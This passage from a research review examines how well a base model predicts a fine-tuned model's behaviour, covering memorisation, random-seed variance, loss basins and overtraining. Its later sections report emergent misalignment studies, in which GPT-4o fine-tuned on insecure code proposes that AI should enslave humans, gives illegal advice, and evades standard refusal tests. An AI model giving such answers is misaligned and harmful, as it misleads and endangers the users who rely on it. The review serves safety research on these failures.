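Sellam and colleagues concluded that a result from one pretrained model may not hold for the pretraining procedure in general, and they devised the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for drawing conclusions from several pretrained models. In their swap experiment, Itzhak and colleagues later found that the base had an influence in much larger models. But they couldn't afford to pretrain their own models, so their results don't separate the effect of the pretraining seed from the effects of the other differences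 between OLMo and T5.

### Predicting what a model will memorise

Measurements of the base model are much better at predicting which passages of the fine-tuning data the fine-tuned model will memorise. This matters to a company whose data include private emails, because a model that has memorised an email may repeat it to a stranger.

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, count a passage as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly under greedy decoding. They leave out passages that the base could already reproduce. For every passage they compute several features, none of which requires the fine-tuned model:

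- how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text
- how surprising the base finds it, and how evenly the surprise is spread over the tokens
- how strongly the passage pushes on the base's weights, and how far the loss on it falls after a single training step, which the researchers then undo

They fine-tuned a model once on a million passages, recorded which ones it memorised, and trained a classifier to predict this from the features. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random memorised passage above a random non-memorised one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also ran the classifier on a second million passages, which it had never seen, and checked its ranking against a separate fine-tuning run on those passages. These are the results for Pythia 1.4B:

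| Fine-tuning data | Share memorised | AUC | Memorised passages found in the top-ranked 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web text) | 0.015% | 0.997 | 94.6% |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.999 | 97.9% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.31% | 0.983 | 73.5% |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 0.944 | 32.8% |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.09% | 0.900 | 7.2% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because, if a model memorises about 4% of the passages, the top 1% can hold only about a quarter of the memorised ones. Even so, WildChat was clearly the hardest case, and its 7.2% is well below a quarter.

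The AUC barely changed across three fine-tuning seeds. The classifier also worked on models it had not been trained on. Its average AUC was 0.924 on a different model family, compared with 0.964 within the same family. A classifier trained on a 0.5-billion-weight model reached an AUC of 0.965 on web text for a 14-billion-weight model, but only 0.734 on WildChat. A developer could therefore do one low-compute run on a small model and use it to screen the data for a large one. When Borkar and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10% of passages and fine-tuned again, the share of code that a Qwen model memorised fell from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%.

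The base doesn't account for all of this success. Pythia's pretraining data are public, so the researchers could check how much each passage overlapped with them. Passages with more overlap generally started with a lower loss or were quicker to learn. But among passages that were equally easy for the base to learn, the memorised ones usually contained far more phrases that recurred elsewhere in the *fine-tuning* data. In one group of mathematics passages, the median number of such repeats was about 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for the others. The features of the base measure how easily it will learn a passage, but they don't measure this repetition in the dataset, which also helps the model memorise the passage.

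Memorisation is probably also unusually easy to predict, because it concerns the text the model trains on and the classifier's features include a single training step, which is a small version of the fine-tuning. Belief bias and harmful advice, by contrast, show up on prompts that may be unrelated to the training data. Borkar and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on plain text continuation, so their results may not carry over to instruction training or reinforcement learning.

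### Does fine-tuning only adjust what is already there?

The base may matter so much because fine-tuning adds little that is new. In support of this view, Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning put a thin wrapper over the model's existing capabilities. A capability hidden by the wrapper could return within a few training steps if further fine-tuning made it useful again. The researchers backed up their synthetic experiments with tests on language models trained on simple stories.

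Later research partly supports the idea. Itzhak and colleagues cite LIMA, an experiment in which fine-tuning on only 1,000 good examples brought out strong abilities, and other studies in which fine-tuning strengthened mechanisms already in the pretrained model. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Wang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can change a model's internal circuits, depending on how complex the task is and how well the model did it beforehand. Light fine-tuning on familiar tasks seems to mostly adjust existing abilities, but this isn't true of all fine-tuning.

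A pretrained model can produce both good and terrible advice because its training data contains plenty of both. Fine-tuning that only changes how often the model gives each kind adds no new ability, but it could turn a safe product into a dangerous one.

The wrapper idea can also be tested. If safety training is a wrapper around a pretrained model, and harmful fine-tuning removes it, the fine-tuned model should behave like the pretrained one.

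### Comparing scores question by question

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made the comparison needed to check this. They used LoRA to fine-tune two instruction-trained bases, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its coding version, on narrow datasets such as insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. They then tested the models on three sets of questions: 24 from the original research on emergent misalignment, 320 from a harmfulness benchmark, and 1,414 everyday questions that they generated with chatbots. For each question they sampled 50 or 100 answers and had another language model rate how harmless each one was, from 0 to 100.

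The base model's scores were almost useless for predicting which questions would go wrong after fine-tuning, because they barely varied. The base, a coding model, averaged between 97 and 100 on each of the 24 questions. After training on insecure code, its averages ranged from 74 to almost 100.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the fine-tuned models with the raw pretrained models that the bases were made from. The pretrained models' scores varied much more. Their correlation with the fine-tuned models' scores on individual questions, averaged over the combinations of model and dataset, was 0.28 for the set of 24 and 0.30 for each of the larger sets.

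A correlation of 0.3 is real but weak. It is real because chance would very rarely produce one that large across hundreds of questions. It is weak because the share of the variation that it explains is its square, 0.09. Even the best straight-line prediction from the pretrained scores would reduce the typical error only by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1-0.3^2}\approx0.954,$$

or less than 5%. Another way to see this is to take two questions at random and guess that the one with the more harmful answers from the pretrained model will also have the more harmful answers after fine-tuning. If the scores followed a bell curve, the guess would be right about 60% of the time, when tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

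The correlations behind this average also vary a lot. In two of the five combinations tested on the 1,414 questions, the correlation was not statistically significant, which for that many questions means it was below about 0.07. The other three must then have averaged roughly 0.5, so the pretrained scores are moderately informative for only some combinations.

The fine-tuned models had not simply reverted to the pretrained ones. In most of the comparisons on the two larger sets, the typical scores differed significantly. On one question, from a user who has had enough of their husband, the pretrained model averaged 68 and the model trained on insecure code averaged 94. On one version of a question about making money quickly, the pretrained model averaged 96 and the fine-tuned model 74. If training on insecure code had only removed a safety wrapper, it is hard to see why the fine-tuned model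 would behave worse than the model underneath. The comparison is imperfect because a pretrained model doesn't follow instructions well and needed a different prompt format.

### What activations add

Zhang and colleagues found that a base model's activations predicted the fine-tuned model's scores better than the base model's own scores did. The activations hold much more information than a score, which reduces the model's answers to a question to a single number.

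They recorded the activations of the pretrained model and of the base on each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for question $i$, and $d_1,\dots,d_{150}$ are 150 randomly chosen directions, then each question gets 150 features,

$$v_{ij}=(a_i\cdot d_j)^2,$$

which measure how strongly its activations point along each direction. The researchers then fitted a linear model that predicted the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores from these features. They used the Lasso, a form of regression that sets the least useful coefficients to zero, and tested it on questions left out of the fitting.

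The features explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. Always guessing the average gave a typical error of about 24 points, and using the features reduced this to between 16.4 and 20.8. Activations from the pretrained model predicted scores about as well as those from the instruction-trained base, which suggests that much of the relevant information was present before instruction training.

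However, the Lasso was fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores on most of the questions and then predicted the rest, so it did not forecast behaviour before fine-tuning. To use it, a developer would have to fine-tune the model and test it on hundreds of questions, which would already show the average level of harm. The method might still help developers choose which questions to test next. Some of its success may also come from topic alone, if the activations show that a question is about money or medicine and such questions tend to get harmful answers.

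Zhang and colleagues point out that the base can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning it on different narrow datasets did not consistently produce similar scores on each question. How thoroughly a model had learned its dataset also mattered. When they fine-tuned one base on the financial data with various learning-rate schedules, the runs with lower training loss were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on the 320 questions.

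### Overlap between training and test prompts

In the last part of the study, Zhang and colleagues examined why fine-tuning on one kind of prompt changes answers to another. They suspected that fine-tuning would affect a test question more if the base model already represented it similarly to the training prompts. This resembles the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, in which fine-tuning also affects other inputs when they overlap with the training inputs.

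They took the base's activations on the training prompts and found the 128 directions along which these varied most. For each test question, they then calculated how much of its activation lay within those directions:

$$\text{overlap}_i=\frac{\|\hat a_i\|}{\|a_i\|},$$

where $a_i$ is the question's activation, measured from the average training prompt, and $\hat a_i$ is the part of it that the 128 directions can reproduce. An overlap of 1 means that the question lies entirely within the space that the training prompts use.

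After fine-tuning, the researchers measured how each question's activation had shifted and whether the training prompts' shifts could account for it. Questions with more overlap before fine-tuning shifted more like the training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity in a middle layer, but only 26% in the final layer. Overlap with random directions, instead of the 128 directions, explained less than 5% in both layers.

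Overlap has an advantage over the pretrained scores and the Lasso features because a developer can calculate it from the base model and the training data alone. It also accounts for the dataset, which a forecast from the base alone can't do. But so far it predicts only how activations will move. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it predicts harmlessness scores, and a question's activations could shift in the same way as those of the training prompts while the model still gives a harmless answer. This part of their work covered only Qwen models fine-tuned with LoRA.

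### When the better base gives the worse model

Developers often have several candidate base models and want to know which will perform best after fine-tuning. The natural choice is the one that performs best before fine-tuning.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared 50 versions of a model with a billion weights. They gave each version another 100 billion tokens of pretraining, varying the mix of text and the training objective. They then fine-tuned them all on commonsense reasoning, answering questions from supplied documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs, they checked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning predicted which model would do better afterwards.

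The standard measurement is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Choosing the model with lower perplexity was right in 33% to 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance, so choosing the one with higher perplexity would have worked better.

The result is probably due in part to how the 50 versions differed. Some were trained to predict the next token, which is what perplexity measures, while others were trained to fill in gaps in a text. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on filling in gaps, it identified the right model in 61% to 70% of pairs. They note that perplexity works much better for comparing models of different sizes, since larger models tend to have lower perplexity and to perform better after fine-tuning.

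Testing the base models on the target task was not reliably better. When the researchers scored each base on answering questions from memory, with a few worked examples in the prompt, the scores picked the better fine-tuned model on that same task in only 47% of pairs. Scores on answering from supplied documents were more useful, picking the better model in 70% to 77% of pairs across the three tasks. A classifier that combined all the measurements was right about 73% to 75% of the time. It was right about 90% of the time when two models ended up far apart but close to guessing when they ended up nearly equal, so it is good enough to discard weak candidates but not to choose between strong ones.

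A base can also improve steadily while the models fine-tuned from it get worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B. The base kept improving on every benchmark they used, up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction training, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on standard reasoning and knowledge tests, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

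Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. They pretrained much smaller models on varying amounts of text and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more text a model had seen, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. If $L(T)$ is the base's loss after $T$ tokens of pretraining and $\Delta(T)$ is the damage that fine-tuning does to it, the loss afterwards is

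$$L_{\text{ft}}(T)=L(T)+\Delta(T).$$

As $T$ grows, the base's loss $L(T)$ falls more and more slowly, while the damage from fine-tuning $\Delta(T)$ keeps rising. Suppose that extra pretraining lowers $L(T)$ by 0.02 and raises $\Delta(T)$ by 0.05. The fine-tuned model's loss is then 0.03 higher, even though the base has improved. Tests of the base measure only $L(T)$, so they can't detect the change in $\Delta(T)$.

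A lower learning rate reduces the damage but can also prevent the model from learning the new task properly. The damage may also depend on model size, since OLMo-7B showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The study leaves open whether larger models would decline after even longer pretraining.

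## Same base and same data, different random seed

Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed start from the same base model, so no test of that model can show how one run will differ from another. The variation between these runs limits how accurately their behaviour can be predicted from the base model and the data, unless the effect of each seed is also known.

### One hundred copies of BERT

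*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports the classic experiment. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, then a leading language model, on the same examples of natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

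All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights. The seed changed only the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small new layer, which turned BERT's output into a choice between the three labels.

On 9,815 new examples from the same source as the training data, the copies behaved very similarly. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies labelled 6,526 of the examples correctly and 526 incorrectly.

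McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, the set of misleading examples used in the MultiBERTs experiment. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% depending on the seed, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Misleading example | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
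| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Added phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The passive sentences are out-of-distribution too, yet every copy failed on them, so behaviour on unfamiliar inputs doesn't always depend on the seed. The seed seems to matter most when the base and the training data don't determine which rule a copy learns. For passives, they apparently led every copy to the same wrong rule.

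### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A task is underspecified if several rules fit the training data equally well, so that the data don't determine which one the model learns.

A model with two weights is enough to show how this works. Its output is

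$$f(x_1,x_2)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2.$$

Suppose the two input features always agree in training, so $x_1=x_2=x$, and the correct output is $x$. The model's output is then $(w_1+w_2)x$, and any weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. The weights $(1,0)$ use only the first feature and $(0,1)$ only the second, but both give the same output on every training example.

Gradient descent settles the matter by where it starts. With squared-error loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, each training step changes the weights by

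$$\Delta w_1=\Delta w_2=-\eta\,(w_1+w_2-1)\,x^2.$$

Both weights always change by the same amount, so the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its starting value. A run that starts at $(0.01,-0.01)$ ends at $(0.51,0.49)$, and one that starts at $(-0.01,0.01)$ ends at $(0.49,0.51)$. Both have zero error whenever the features agree. But on the input $(1,-1)$, where the features disagree, the first run outputs $0.02$ and the second $-0.02$. If the sign of the output decides the label, the two models give opposite labels whenever the features disagree.

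The outcome is therefore very sensitive to the starting weights, and a test on data like the training data would never reveal this sensitivity. Anyone who knows the starting weights can still predict the finished model's label on $(1,-1)$ by calculating $w_1-w_2$ before training. Training doesn't change the output on that input, so the forecast of no change is exactly right there.

In real fine-tuning, the seed also fixes the starting weights, but researchers have no comparably simple quantity that training leaves unchanged and that determines the model's answers. They usually have to run the training to find out how a given seed will affect the model's behaviour.

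Adding the right training examples can remove the ambiguity. If the two-weight model also trains on the input $(1,-1)$ with a correct output of 1, then $w_1-w_2$ must equal 1 and the only solution is $(1,0)$, wherever training starts. McCoy and colleagues suggested training on a wider range of sentence structures, or using models with stronger built-in preferences for some rules over others.

### Separate loss basins

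In the two-weight model, any blend of the two solutions is also a solution, because its weights still sum to 1. So the loss barrier between the two solutions is zero, even though they give opposite answers. Some of the BERT models had clear barriers between them.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the straight paths between pairs of the 100 models. Using ordinary examples from the original task, they measured the largest loss barrier on any stretch of each path. The models fell into two groups, of 88 and 12. Loss stayed low on paths within a group but rose on paths between groups, as if each group lay in its own valley, which researchers call a basin.

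The larger group averaged 30.1% on the misleading examples with overlapping words, and the smaller group 9.6%. On the original task, the averages were 84.4% and 83.9%. The smaller group seemed to ignore sentence structure and rely on shared words. The larger group was more sensitive to structure, but this led to other mistakes, such as treating "the artist slept" as following from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The larger group generalised better, but it still did worse than guessing on the word-overlap examples.

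Training is path-dependent if details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the examples, affect the final model. Juneja and colleagues looked for path dependence in another 100 BERT models, which they had trained to recognise duplicate questions. These models also formed two groups. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved to the larger one late in training, while those near the centre of either group moved closer to it. An early checkpoint might therefore show which group the final model will belong to.

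Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where the original models differ internally. They took the 10 models that did best on the word-overlap examples and the 10 that did worst, and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Accuracy barely fell when the join came early. When more than about three-quarters of the layers came from the first model, accuracy clearly fell if a good generaliser was joined to a bad one, but still barely fell if both were of the same kind. The models seem to have built similar features and then used them differently in the last few layers.

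Both methods found the difference using only in-distribution examples, on which the models' scores were nearly equal. A developer with several runs could do the same without guessing which unusual inputs will cause trouble. The methods can show that two runs differ, but not which is better.

Models in separate basins don't always behave very differently. In the task of identifying duplicate questions, the two groups scored 43.6% and 42.4% on a set of misleading examples. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one model out of 48 lay apart from the rest, and it generalised best.

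The barriers shrank considerably when Juneja and colleagues trained the new layer first, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole model. Training one layer on its own is a much simpler problem with no separate valleys, so every run starts the main part of fine-tuning from a similar place. But performance on the misleading examples changed only slightly.

### The butterfly effect

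A new seed changes the whole order of the training data, so it can't show how small a disturbance is enough to change the result. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured this directly:

1. They chose a network with random or pretrained weights.
2. They trained it up to a chosen step.
3. They copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights.
4. They trained both networks to the end on the same examples in the same order, with calculations that repeat exactly.
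5. They measured the loss barrier between the finished networks, the distance between their weights, and the similarity of their activations.

Without the change in step 3, the two networks came out identical, so any difference at the end must have grown from that change.

The first experiments used small image classifiers trained from random weights. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier between the changed and unchanged networks by the end of training. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, of about 10% of the network's initial scale, produced any barrier. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's didn't reduce the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions.

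Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. This should make a fine-tuned model's behaviour easier to predict from its base, since fine-tuning starts well after the most chaotic part of training. The result also fits the finding that changes late in training matter less than early ones.

In the language models, more pretraining didn't always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. On one of these, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the last checkpoint also gave the best models, which scored 91% after fine-tuning, compared with 89% and 84% for the earlier ones.

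When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, longer pretraining could again make it less stable. Springer, Goyal and colleagues had found that longer pretraining left models of this kind more fragile. Kwok and colleagues suggest that this fragility also explains their BERT result, but they didn't test this.

Image classifiers whose weights ended further apart had larger barriers between them, but in the fine-tuned language models, weight distance had little or no correlation with barrier size. Juneja and colleagues, however, found that distance separated their two groups of BERT models very clearly. Both findings can be true if distance distinguishes groups that lie far apart but doesn't predict the size of the barrier between any two models.

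These experiments are better evidence about training than about behaviour, because a barrier between two models doesn't establish how often they give different answers. The fine-tuning results are also averages over only two repetitions. Still, the experiments help explain why fixing the seed may not make a run repeatable. The tiny differences that graphics processors introduce can grow in the same way as a deliberate change to the weights. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs of phi-1.5, a small language model, with the *same* seed varied about as much as six runs with different seeds (standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 percentage points).

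### Average scores and individual answers

Average scores vary much more between runs when the dataset is small. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned a larger BERT 2,100 times across four tasks. The standard deviation across runs was 0.28 percentage points with 67,000 training examples and 6.9 points with 2,500. On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed, scoring about the same as always choosing the most common label.

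Dodge and colleagues also combined each set of starting values for the new layer with each order of the data, and found that the two contributed about equally to the variation, even though the new layer held only 0.0006% of the model's weights. One set of starting values ranked first of 25 on two tasks, second of 25 on another, and third of 15 on the fourth. So starting weights may help to predict results in real networks too, though far less precisely than in the two-weight model.

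An average can stay almost constant while the answers behind it change. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, call a change in the overall score a macro effect and a change in individual answers a micro effect. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with longer pretraining, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. For every pair of runs, they counted how often the answers matched, whether or not they were right. These are four of the tasks:

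| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Matching answers between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions | 92.0% | 0.07 | 96.0% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.1% |
| Choosing a cause or effect | 73.2% | 12.83 | 67.6% |

On duplicate questions, accuracy hardly moved, but two runs still disagreed on 4% of the answers. To see whether this is a lot, suppose that each model is right 92% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. There are only two possible answers, so they would disagree whenever exactly one of them was wrong, which is

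$$2\times0.92\times0.08\approx14.7\%$$

of the time. The actual figure is much lower, so the runs share most of their mistakes, as one would expect from models with the same base and data. But if a website used such a model on a million pairs of questions, changing the seed would change about 40,000 answers with almost no effect on accuracy.

*Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) uses the term "fine-tuning multiplicity" for conflicting predictions from equally accurate models. The paper studies models that make predictions from tables of data. If a bank used such a model to decide on loans, the seed could determine whether a particular applicant was refused, and the model's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

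Runs with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten RoBERTa runs on one dataset had an average accuracy of 51.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Their recall, the share of actual positives they identified, averaged 59.0%, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points. Some runs labelled far more cases positive than others did, though their accuracy was about equally poor.

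The average score across seeds sometimes matches no individual run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models from scratch to add numbers and tested them on longer sums. At many model sizes, the runs fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster, with the average in the gap between them.

### Have large models outgrown the seed?

BERT is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning it for these tasks requires adding a layer with random weights. A modern language model can answer in text using its existing layers, so full fine-tuning adds no random weights, although LoRA still does. One could reasonably argue that large models are no longer this sensitive to the seed and that the 100-BERT experiment is only of historical interest.

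Some of the evidence supports this. In *AQLoRA*, results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, varied little across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points for one fine-tuning method and 0.11 for another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that two models with a billion weights each refused nearly the same prompts when they shared a base and differed only in the seed for later training (a correlation of 0.984). The correlation was lower when their pretraining seeds differed (0.811) or when pretraining was rerun from the same seed (0.844).

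Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between copies of a model that differed only in their pretraining seed. Copies of the larger models slowly became more alike late in training, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. But the largest model had only 410 million weights. Predictions for rare words were further apart at the end of training than before it. If the same holds for fine-tuning, agreement on common inputs would be a poor guide to agreement on unusual ones.

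The small spread in Qwen's scores is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 2019, the average scores within each of the two groups of BERT models had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on the original task, close to Qwen's. The BERT models' dependence on the seed showed up only when somebody tested them on misleading sentences.

People also cite RoBERTa as more stable. Juneja and colleagues found that its fine-tuned versions generalised better than BERT's on the misleading examples and formed no clear groups. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, builds on this result and on successful attempts to average the weights of several fine-tuned models. It argues that fine-tuning becomes less path-dependent as pretraining approaches convergence, the point where further training would bring little improvement. Developers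 usually stop pretraining large language models well before that point, so the post concludes that fine-tuning them is probably path-dependent.

The role the post gives to pretraining is doubtful, though the post is openly speculative and its conclusion may be right. The barriers between RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, although they did not divide the models into groups as they had with BERT. Zhou and colleagues found large seed effects in RoBERTa on several tasks. The BERT and OLMo experiments by Kwok and colleagues are also evidence against any simple rule that more pretraining makes fine-tuning more repeatable.

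A fine-tuned model's score can vary with the random seed used to sample its answers, as well as the seed used in training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. The standard deviation of their scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points, and the variation was largest on mathematics tests with only 30 or 40 questions. Someone who compared two fine-tuned models on one set of answers each could easily mistake this noise for an effect of training.

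Kirouane and Petrocheilos used greedy decoding in their Greek experiments, which removed random variation from sampling. They found that training with a different seed moved the score roughly twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. That error bar covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions, so a reader who relied on it could mistake an ordinary difference between seeds for a real improvement.

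In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more than the base. The direction of the change was therefore easy to predict, but its size was less predictable. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, though some of that gap may come from sampling.

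Seeds can matter much more when training is close to failing. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes Llama 2 runs on a dataset in which 40% of the labels were deliberately wrong. Depending on the seed, the model either learned the task despite the errors or collapsed. If a developer had done only one run, their conclusion about whether the model tolerates bad labels might have depended on the seed.

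The fine-tuning method also affects how much results vary across seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using the same 15 seeds for both. In one comparison, the standard deviations across seeds differed fivefold between the methods, and some LoRA runs were unusually poor. However, at the learning rates selected for comparing the methods, every LoRA run came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning's median. Some poor results that seem to come from the seed may therefore come from a badly chosen learning rate.

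Larger models may be more sensitive to the seed in some respects, not less. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) describes an experiment with 10 pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each pretrained model. The fine-tuning seed caused more variation in individual predictions in the larger models than in the smaller ones. This isn't strong evidence about current models, because the models tested were small by today's standards.

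Large models probably no longer have some of BERT's problems, such as runs that fail completely on small, clean datasets. It is much less clear that their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has stopped depending on the seed, and emergent misalignment also varies between seeds. Most of the experiments on larger models used three to five seeds and reported average scores. The 100-BERT experiment combined many more runs with a test on which different rules gave different answers. Repeating that combination takes a lot of computing time. Juneja and colleagues needed about 500 GPU hours to fine-tune 100 BERT models to detect duplicate questions, and each of those models was tiny compared with Qwen2.5-7B.

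## Small changes in the data or the length of training

Developers control the training data and when to stop training, unlike the effects of a random seed. Small differences in the data or the stopping point can decide whether fine-tuning damages a model's general behaviour or leaves it unchanged. A test of the base model gives the same forecast in both cases, so the forecast must be wrong in at least one of them.

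### The same code with a different request

The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported their experiments in February 2025 and describe them in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of similar requests, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to code. For instance, it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and it gave blatantly illegal advice. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict this. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

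Two controls make this a strong experiment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on similar requests answered with secure code, and separately on the same insecure code with requests that asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class about security. Neither model became broadly misaligned. The base model's rate of 0% was therefore a good forecast for these two models but a bad one for the original insecure-code model, which differed from the teaching version only in the wording of the requests in its training data.

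Another control model had learned to comply with harmful requests, but it didn't volunteer harmful answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model did volunteer such answers, yet it still refused most openly harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could have missed the problem.

The 20% figure is less reliable than the contrast between the models. The eight questions were picked because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they repeated the GPT-4o experiment with the original eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after secure code. The gap also depended heavily on the question. When asked for its wish, the insecure-code model had an average alignment score of 66%, compared with 98% for the secure-code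 model. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the scores were 91% and 94%.

The format of the question also affects how often the models give misaligned answers. When Betley and colleagues asked the insecure-code models to write their answers inside a Python template, the rate of misaligned answers rose in all of them, including some that had seemed fine in plain text. A tester who asks only ordinary questions could miss a change that appears when the prompt looks more like the training data.

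### When training goes on too long

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how widely the result holds. They fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on about 5,400 examples of insecure or secure code, using two random seeds for all but one model. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A typical prompt began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One base model continued with "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code and with a threat of violence after fine-tuning on insecure code.

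Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, so they measured how far the insecure-code model's average score fell below the secure-code model's. They counted a model as consistently misaligned if this gap was statistically significant on both seeds. Only two of the 12 models qualified, and three more had a significant gap on one seed. The last column below gives the share of the insecure-code task that the model had learned by the last checkpoint before a significant gap appeared.

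| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Task learned before the gap appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93%, 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 97%, 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 87% (second seed) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 99% (second seed) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 100% (second seed) |

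The two seeds differed less than "on one seed only" suggests. Llama's first gap narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's first gap was larger than either of Qwen3-235B's, both of which counted as significant. In all five models, the two seeds moved in the same direction. But the size of the gap varied a lot, and two seeds are too few to measure that variation well.

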